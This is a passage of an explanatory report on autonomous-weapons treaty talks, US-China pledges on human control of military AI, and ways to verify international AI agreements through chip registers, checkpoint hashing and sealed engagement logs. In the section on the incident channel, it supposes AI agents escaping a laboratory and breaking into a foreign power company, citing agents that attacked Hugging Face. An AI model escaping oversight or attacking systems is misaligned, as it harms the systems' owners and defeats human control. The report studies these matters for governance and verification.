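| Peru's committee chair | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Under the final document, the expert group will draft an instrument that specifies which principles and requirements of the law of war apply to these weapons and how states should implement them. The parties endorsed the September elements as the starting point. The group will also consider whether the law of war needs further development. Its report, due in 2028, will recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group must agree on the report by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block that recommendation as well. The first session will run from 1 to 5 March 2027.

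Switzerland, which presided, called the result a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). This has some merit because the old mandate was to list elements and the new one is to write the instrument itself. The ICRC regretted that states had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate", according to the legal news service Jurist.

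The outcome fell short of what most governments would accept, according to campaigners' counts. Automated Decision Research, which monitors these talks, recorded 42 countries in September 2025 that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, and over 70 a year later (*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). During the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). That title slightly overstates the support, because Jurist describes the same 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. France, for example, said in September that the mandate could be to negotiate, but that it would work towards whatever could win consensus.

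### Is the existing law of war enough?

Russia and the United States are right that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Whatever weapon they use, attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid harm to civilians that is excessive relative to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. Many states must also review the legality of any new weapon before they use it.

The law assumes that a person judges the situation at about the time of the attack. With an autonomous weapon, that person may have made the last decision hours earlier and many kilometres away. Existing law requires the commander to take feasible precautions, but it sets no limit on how long or over what area a weapon may search, and no minimum for how often someone must check that the facts still hold. Two careful military lawyers could therefore cite the same rules and reach opposite conclusions about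 Picket.

Responsibility is also unclear. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it. If a commander uses a properly tested weapon within its limits and it kills a surrendering soldier, probably nobody has committed a crime. The state would still be responsible and might owe compensation. The principle that responsibility cannot pass to machines is sensible, but it does not establish which person bears it.

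The 1995 protocol banning blinding lasers weakens the argument that general rules make specific ones unnecessary. The law already forbade weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but governments disagreed about whether blinding lasers did so. The protocol settled the question. New rules on autonomous weapons would likewise be most useful where people applying the existing rules in good faith disagree about a weapon.

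The strongest American argument concerns precision. If a weapon with autonomous guidance hits the right vehicle more often than a soldier using a remote control with a failing radio link, banning it could lead to more civilian deaths. This is a good argument against banning all autonomy, but neither the ICRC nor the December draft proposes that. It is a much weaker argument for deleting a requirement that the weapon work reliably.

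### Can a treaty define autonomy?

Some old weapons fire without anyone's approval at that moment. A landmine explodes when someone steps on it, and some ships' guns shoot down incoming missiles automatically. A definition of autonomous weapons that covered every such device would restrict defences that states want to keep, but requiring human-like reasoning would exclude every weapon.

The experts' description classifies a weapon by the tasks it performs without a person, not by how intelligent it is. The American delegate praised it as flexible and clear. In September states added that a weapon falls outside the description if the person who plans or carries out the attack determines the specific target and the timing. This sensibly excludes a missile aimed at a particular building, but it also creates a new boundary to argue over. Suppose Picket showed each target to an operator, who had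 three seconds to cancel the shot. The operator would usually do nothing, and the text does not settle whether doing nothing amounts to a decision. States adopted the description partly because each could read it in its own way, so the subtitle of EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), "Consensus Without Agreement?", is a fair question.

The word "lethal" causes a similar dispute. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* warns that an instrument limited to some types of autonomous weapon would leave the others unregulated. The December draft dealt with this by including weapons that can damage or injure without killing.

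A harder problem is that a software setting can determine whether a drone needs human permission to attack, and that setting can be changed from one day to the next. This would make it difficult to define autonomous weapons in a treaty that banned owning them, and inspectors would struggle to find them. A treaty that restricts how armies use the weapons depends less on a perfect definition, because investigators can ask what a weapon did in a given attack and who decided it. The drafts mostly restrict use, so disputes over definition are a weak reason for refusing to negotiate.

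### The General Assembly route

The United Nations General Assembly can decide by majority vote. On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to adopt a resolution urging the convention's parties to move on to negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The comparable resolution in 2025 received 156 votes in the committee. American opposition is recent, since only Russia, North Korea and Belarus voted against a similar text in the full Assembly in 2024.

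These resolutions do not bind anyone, and a vote for negotiations is a smaller commitment than a vote for a treaty. But the Assembly can also adopt the text of a treaty. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade. Its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could do the same with a text from Geneva, or ask the Assembly to start its own negotiations. In September Panama mentioned another option. Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties can call a conference on a new protocol, though by custom the conference would probably still need consensus to adopt one.

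Some supporters of a treaty want to keep the talks in Geneva. South Africa called for a clear negotiating mandate in September but warned that moving to other forums would deepen divisions. Løvold, by contrast, concludes that states serious about legal rules must now pursue them elsewhere.

### A treaty without the major military powers

States have negotiated weapons treaties outside the convention before. In 1996 its parties tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban them. Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban, which they signed in Ottawa in December 1997. In November 2006 the parties failed to agree on negotiations about cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Norway led a similar process that produced a treaty by May 2008. The United States, Russia, China and India joined neither treaty.

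Both treaties still achieved a great deal. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the trade in them has largely ended. A Red Cross adviser quoted in 虎嗅网's *美俄在联合国闭门删掉了AI武器的“人类刹车”，11月将迎关键一役* (2026) argues that such treaties work by setting norms that even non-members hesitate to break. Some evidence supports this. The last American manufacturer of cluster bombs stopped making them in 2016, although the United States had never signed the treaty banning them.

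The war in Ukraine showed how weak those norms can be under pressure. Russia has used both weapons extensively, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and landmines in 2024. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to withdraw from the cluster munitions treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. ThePrint attributes the withdrawals to fear of Russia. Ukraine could not lawfully leave the landmine treaty because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing state is at war. In 2025 it announced that it was suspending its obligations instead.

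The states that have left the landmine treaty are those with the most reason to expect an invasion, though about 160 states remain. A ban that members abandon when they feel threatened offers least protection where war is most likely. A treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to sustain, because armies can usually find a substitute for mines but may have none for a drone that keeps working after the enemy has jammed its radio link. An army that renounced such drones could lose to one that had not. 日本時事新聞 makes this point about Japan, whose neighbours include Russia, China and North Korea. If those states stayed out, the treaty would limit Japan's weapons but not theirs.

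This argument is convincing against a broad ban but much less so against a narrow one. A state that renounced Locust would give up very little, because a weapon its own commanders cannot predict also endangers their troops. Restricting other autonomous weapons to attacking tanks, ships and radars would still let an army stop an armoured invasion with jam-resistant drones. Giving up Picket would be a greater loss, and frontline states might refuse. A treaty with only the first two rules could still be worth having. It would bind most of the world's governments, including many that buy weapons from the major powers, so manufacturers would have a reason to build products those customers could lawfully use.

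## American and Chinese pledges on human control and the problem of verification

In October 2026 the United States voted against negotiating rules on autonomous weapons, and China abstained. Outside the United Nations, the two governments have been making each other promises about AI. Both have published a sentence on nuclear weapons, and they have agreed to hold regular talks. An American official has also described a broader promise about military decisions, which neither government has put in writing.

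### What the two governments have said

On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the statement in their accounts of the meeting. It was the first of its kind by a Chinese leader, but it did not define human control or provide any way to verify it.

Officials had held one formal dialogue on AI in Geneva that May, but no second round followed. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the governments agreed to start new talks (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The first session took place just before Xi visited Washington in September, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

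The September summit produced two nearly identical announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments said they would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while China's version uses "AI". This trivial difference shows that each government writes its own account of what they agreed. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) adds that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

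On 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that officials had held technical talks but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes a narrower statement from the same interview, that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement.

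In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate on AI safety and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions or report that Trump agreed. On the same day, Trump spoke against global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). By 28 November neither side had explained how the military agreement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

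Bessent's two versions would have different effects. Picket, the invented line of automatic guns from the previous section, might break a rule that humans must be involved in any military decision, because nobody approves each shot, but it would not break a rule about major operations. Neither version would have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, because people were involved in that decision. Bessent may have been speaking loosely in a television interview, but without a text nobody can tell which version the presidents meant.

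### AI in nuclear command

In a nuclear command system, satellites and radars scan for attacks, officers and computers assess whether a warning is real, a leader decides what to do, and communication links carry the order. The Lima statement covers only the leader's decision, although AI is more likely to be useful in assessing warnings.

That judgement can in effect determine the president's decision. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a president might have less than ten minutes to decide how to respond. If software reports that an attack is almost certain, the president keeps formal control but has little time to find a reason to disagree. The experiments on automation bias described earlier suggest that many people would accept the software's answer.

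On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five. Sunlight reflected from clouds had probably triggered the warning. An automated system trained on simulated attacks might have reached the same conclusion as Petrov, but nobody could test it on real nuclear attacks.

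Most people would find some forms of human control alarming. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, let leaders delegate the decision to retaliate in advance. A small crew in a bunker could order a retaliatory launch if leaders had activated the system, sensors detected nuclear explosions, and communication with the leadership was lost. People still made the final decision, so Perimeter would arguably comply with the Lima statement.

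The American government made a more precise promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which said that a human would remain "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. Because it includes informing the decision, the promise also covers warning systems. China has published no pledge as detailed.

### What a pledge can do without inspectors

A pledge works best when each side would want to keep it anyway. Few leaders want a machine to start a nuclear war, but they might automate part of the process if they feared a rival had done so and could strike faster. A credible promise reduces that fear. It also helps at home, because an officer who thinks a proposed system goes too far can cite the president's promise.

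How much a government must trust its rival before holding back depends on the stakes. In Carlsmith's example from the opening section, racing to superintelligence was worth 0.5 to a government, and joint restraint was worth 0.9 times the value it placed on a shared world order. Suppose the government values a shared order at 0.8 and an order led by its rival at 0.2. If both sides hold back, it gets 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If it holds back while the rival races, there is a 60 per cent chance of extinction, so it gets 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08. Holding back is the better choice only if the government thinks the rival is at least 66 per cent likely to hold back too. A spoken promise might raise a suspicious government's estimate from 30 to 40 per cent, which would not change its decision. Inspections could raise that estimate much further.

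Former American officials told Chow that the dialogue also gives Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China presumably learns about the United States in the same way.

The incident channel could be the most useful result so far, but it lacks the details it needs to work. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent wants each country to be able to alert the other quickly when one of its models causes serious trouble, but neither government has said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear which incidents would qualify. By comparison, a 1988 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of certain missile launches, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. Each side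 could then watch the launch to check whether the notice was accurate.

Suppose AI agents escape from an American laboratory, as those that attacked Hugging Face did, and break into a Chinese power company. China would see an attack from American servers. A message saying that no government ordered the attack would help only if China believed it. But the message could also list the network addresses and software the agents used, which Chinese engineers could check against their own records within hours. The two governments could agree now to include these details in such messages.

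Crisis communication also depends on both sides being willing to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two countries need a habit of talking before a crisis. Regular test messages and joint exercises would be an easy way to build one.

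### Two weapons treaties, one with inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention is an example of a treaty that relies on promises. It took effect in March 1975 and now has nearly 190 parties. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

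The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected an accident at the plant but could not prove it.

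Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed the secret programme. In January 1991 American and British experts visited four of its sites. Their hosts had removed evidence and gave false explanations, but the visitors still saw equipment that made little sense for vaccine research. In 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

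Negotiators worked on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would fail to catch cheats while exposing commercial secrets and defensive research. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would pioneer an AI system to verify the convention. Software may help analyse trade records and scientific papers, but inspectors would still need access to facilities because the same tank can produce a vaccine or a weapon.

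The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, has 193 parties and a permanent inspectorate in The Hague. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 500 staff and costs its members roughly €80 million a year. Its system has three parts:

- **Declarations.** Each state lists its weapons, the plants that made them, and commercial sites that handle certain chemicals.
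- **Routine inspections.** Inspectors confirmed the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, a task the United States completed last, in July 2023. They also visit about 240 industrial sites in a typical year.
- **Challenge inspections.** Any party can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another party's territory. The accused state cannot refuse, although it may cover sensitive equipment. Only a three-quarters vote of the 41-member Executive Council, within 12 hours, can stop the inspection.

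No state is known to have used the third power, which is to demand an inspection. A government that does so is making a public accusation, and if inspectors find nothing, the accused state looks innocent.

The convention has also failed to stop determined cheats. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which inspectors saw removed or destroyed, but its forces went on using sarin and chlorine. After the government fell in December 2024, the OPCW received information about more than 100 sites that might be connected to the programme, several times the number Syria had declared. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Less than six months later, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Soviet-designed nerve agent against a former Russian spy. Britain blamed Russia, which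 denied involvement.

Inspectors evidently do better with large stockpiles than with small hidden ones. Even when they fail to prevent a breach, they can establish the facts quickly. Sarin killed scores of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017, and the OPCW confirmed its use within three months. An official admission about Sverdlovsk took 13 years. Faster answers do not guarantee punishment, though. Russia used its Security Council veto to protect Syria, and the convention's members went no further than suspending some of Syria's rights, including its vote, in 2021.

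### Counting chips, power and buildings

Training a frontier model is hard to hide because it takes so many chips and so much electricity. An Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022, might perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. At that rate, a developer would need about 32,000 of them to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, in 90 days. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw roughly 45 megawatts, as much as nearly 40,000 American homes. Newer chips reduce the number needed, but not by enough to hide the site.

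Governments can already look for such sites without anyone's permission. Satellite images can show the buildings and cooling equipment, and electricity and trade records provide further evidence. These methods show where large data centres probably are, but not what the chips inside are doing.

A chip register would fill in some of the detail. Manufacturers would report each sale, owners would report each transfer, and inspectors would check serial numbers. This needs no new science, and only a few firms make the most advanced chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring exported AI chips to be able to confirm their location. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built optional software to do this. The usual method is to measure how long a chip takes to reply to a coded question from a server at a known location. Signals travel through optical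 fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip must be within 200 kilometres of the server.

The register's weakness is the chips already in circulation. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its central estimate of 140,000 is more than four times the number in the example above. A register would need an initial amnesty or a thorough search to account for such chips.

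Inspectors could visit data centres now and count the chips, as American and Soviet inspectors began doing at each other's missile sites in 1988. China has accepted hundreds of visits from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), so it does not reject all foreign inspection. But occasional visits would miss a lot. Suppose a country has 50 large data centres and inspectors visit five at random each month. If one centre hosts a secret three-month training run, the inspectors have a 27 per cent chance of visiting it before the run ends. With 20 visits a month, the chance rises to 78 per cent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civilian nuclear programmes, also uses cameras and seals because visits alone can miss things.

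### Checking a computation without learning its secrets

An inspector who reaches the right building still has to find out whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The owner will not want to reveal the model, the data or the customers.

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check a developer's account of how it trained a model, and many later plans build on it. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals and deposits a hash of each one. A hash is a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. Later, an inspector picks one interval, and a sealed computer repeats that part of the training with the declared data and code. The inspector learns only whether the result matches the next saved copy. If it does, the developer's account of that interval is probably true.

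This has not yet worked at the scale of a frontier model between rival states. Even without cheating, two runs can differ slightly because of rounding, so the test needs a tolerance that a cheat might exploit. Both governments must also trust the sealed computer, but the inspectors fear that the host has tampered with it, and the host fears that it contains a transmitter. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on the same problem for nuclear materials from weapons. They built prototypes that showed only whether an object met an agreed standard, but never put them into regular use.

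Secure areas inside a chip might one day make verification cheaper. They encrypt a computation and produce a signed statement of what software ran. Companies sell chips with this feature, but it mainly protects customers from remote attackers, and a government cheating on a treaty would have physical access to the machine. In October 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with such access could defeat these protections on systems from Intel, AMD and Nvidia with equipment costing less than $1,000. A zero-knowledge proof could also show mathematically that a computation followed the rules without revealing its contents, but producing one for a full frontier training run remains far too expensive.

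Mauricio Baker and colleagues reviewed these options in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They describe six largely independent layers of verification, including features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. A state that cheated would have to defeat every layer. They conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI development, but that some of the technology does not exist yet and other parts still need to be tested by serious attempts to break them. The layers that rely on people could start soonest, and insiders have exposed violations before, as a defector did with Biopreparat.

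### A weapon that changes after the inspector leaves

Paul Nitze, who negotiated arms agreements for the United States, argued that verification is effective if it detects a militarily significant violation in time to respond. A large training run takes months, so a monthly check could meet that standard. A monthly check would not work for the software setting described in the previous section, because an army can change the setting seconds after an inspector leaves.

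The most practical way to verify compliance is to check afterwards how an army used a weapon. Counting weapons would not help, because the permitted and forbidden versions are physically identical. Banning the necessary processors would not help either, since ordinary phones contain chips that can recognise a vehicle.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed sealed records for this in 2013. For each engagement, Picket would record the time, the sensor image, how the software classified the target, and any command from an operator. It would send only a hash of the record to an outside body, so the army could keep the record itself secret. If someone later accused the army of shooting a surrendering soldier, investigators could ask for the record and recalculate the hash. A mismatch would prove that someone had altered the record.

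Each hash could also include the one before it, so that a missing record would break the chain. If Picket had fired 20 times but the army produced only 17 records, investigators would know three were missing. But the system could not show that the original record was true. An army might program the gun to log a human command that nobody gave, or switch off the recorder. Drones often destroy themselves in an attack, and jamming may prevent them from sending anything. An army could also refuse to hand over the file.

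The hashing and the recorders are ordinary technology, and many armies already keep detailed engagement data for their own use, but exchanging such records between states that might fight each other remains untested. Battlefield evidence can provide a rough check. If a drone finds and hits a moving vehicle after losing its radio link, it was probably choosing or following the target itself. An opponent who captures such a drone can also examine its software.

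Human control of nuclear command is even harder to verify, because no government will let a rival inspect the systems that warn of an attack and transmit launch orders. Knowing those systems' weaknesses could help the rival disable them. The Lima statement will therefore probably remain an unverified promise. The two governments could still exchange written descriptions of the tasks they reserve for people. The American government has already published an outline of its own.

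### A halt needs the same inspectors

Sceptics often object that a halt would be hard to verify. An international rule that developers must test and report large training runs faces the same difficulty, because someone has to find the unreported runs. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) call for a halt and acknowledge that much of what it requires is still missing. They want governments to have an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development if they decide to. Their list of about 400 research questions includes which computing power governments would need to monitor during a halt and how they could tell whether known data centres were violating it.

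A halt is simpler to check in one way, because any large new training run breaks it and inspectors don't need to judge whether the developer's safety work was good enough. But companies would go on serving existing models, so inspectors would still have to distinguish training from ordinary use. Training has usually required much faster connections between chips than serving does, so inspectors could look for those connections or limit them. Reinforcement learning weakens this test because a model spends much of that process producing answers, which looks a lot like serving customers and can run at several sites at once.

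A country also has more to gain from cheating on a halt than on a reporting rule, because everyone else has stopped. A halt therefore needs better verification for as long as it lasts. If the computation required for a given ability halves every eight months, an ability that needs the 32,000 chips in the earlier example would need about 4,000 after two years and 500 after four, so inspectors would have to search for ever smaller sites. The same trend would affect a reporting rule, but a missed report does less damage than a secret project that overtakes everyone during a halt.

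Barnett and Scher also describe a world in which nobody consents to inspection and states restrain one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. This depends on spying, so companies would need security strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see their progress. California and the European Union both require developers to describe or strengthen their security, and if that protects models from theft, it could also make such spying harder. Agreed inspections would let countries protect their models and still monitor one another's progress.

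### Who would do the inspecting

Chinese institutions have also begun to argue for verification in civilian AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) had contributors from Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, and a Cambridge researcher was one of its three leaders. It recommends coordinated checks so that people can compare safety commitments with what developers do. It assessed 24 countries and found most weaker in verification than in setting up institutions. Fewer than 30 per cent had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The report does not cover military AI or represent any government's position.

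Several international bodies for AI have been set up or proposed, with very different roles. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel in August 2025 to assess evidence on AI. A month earlier, China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that would certify whether each country regulates its developers properly. Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a treaty in 2025 that relies on the testing institutes several governments already run. MIRI's draft treaty for a halt goes furthest, with a body that would track chips and inspect the sites that use them.

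| Body | Members | Powers | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW, for comparison | 193 states | Routine and challenge inspections | Members' dues |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, serving as individuals | Reports on civilian AI; no inspections | UN support and donations |
| China's proposed organisation | Open to all states | Cooperation and shared standards; no inspections proposed | Not set out in the proposal |
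| Trager and colleagues | States that agree to common standards | Certifies national regulators; members restrict trade with uncertified countries | Left open |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Treaty parties, through their AI safety institutes | Audits above a compute threshold; can pause development | Presumably national budgets |

Broad membership gives an inspection body legitimacy, but one with few members could start sooner. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China about 15 per cent. An inspection agreement between those two countries would cover most of the sites that matter now. Other countries would have good reason to want to join, since they would otherwise bear the risks without any say. Data centres could also move to countries outside the agreement.

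States have avoided challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention because requesting one amounts to an accusation. An AI agency should therefore rely on frequent routine visits, which imply no suspicion. It should also be able to publish its findings without a vote, because a veto would protect the countries with the largest AI programmes.

Verification proposals give the least detail on funding, although the sums are small compared with the size of the industry. If companies buy $200 billion of AI chips a year, a levy of 0.1 per cent would raise $200 million, more than twice the OPCW's budget. The revenue would also grow with the number of chips to inspect. But a handful of governments would have to collect the levy from the manufacturers, and any of them could stop passing the money on if it disliked what the inspectors found.
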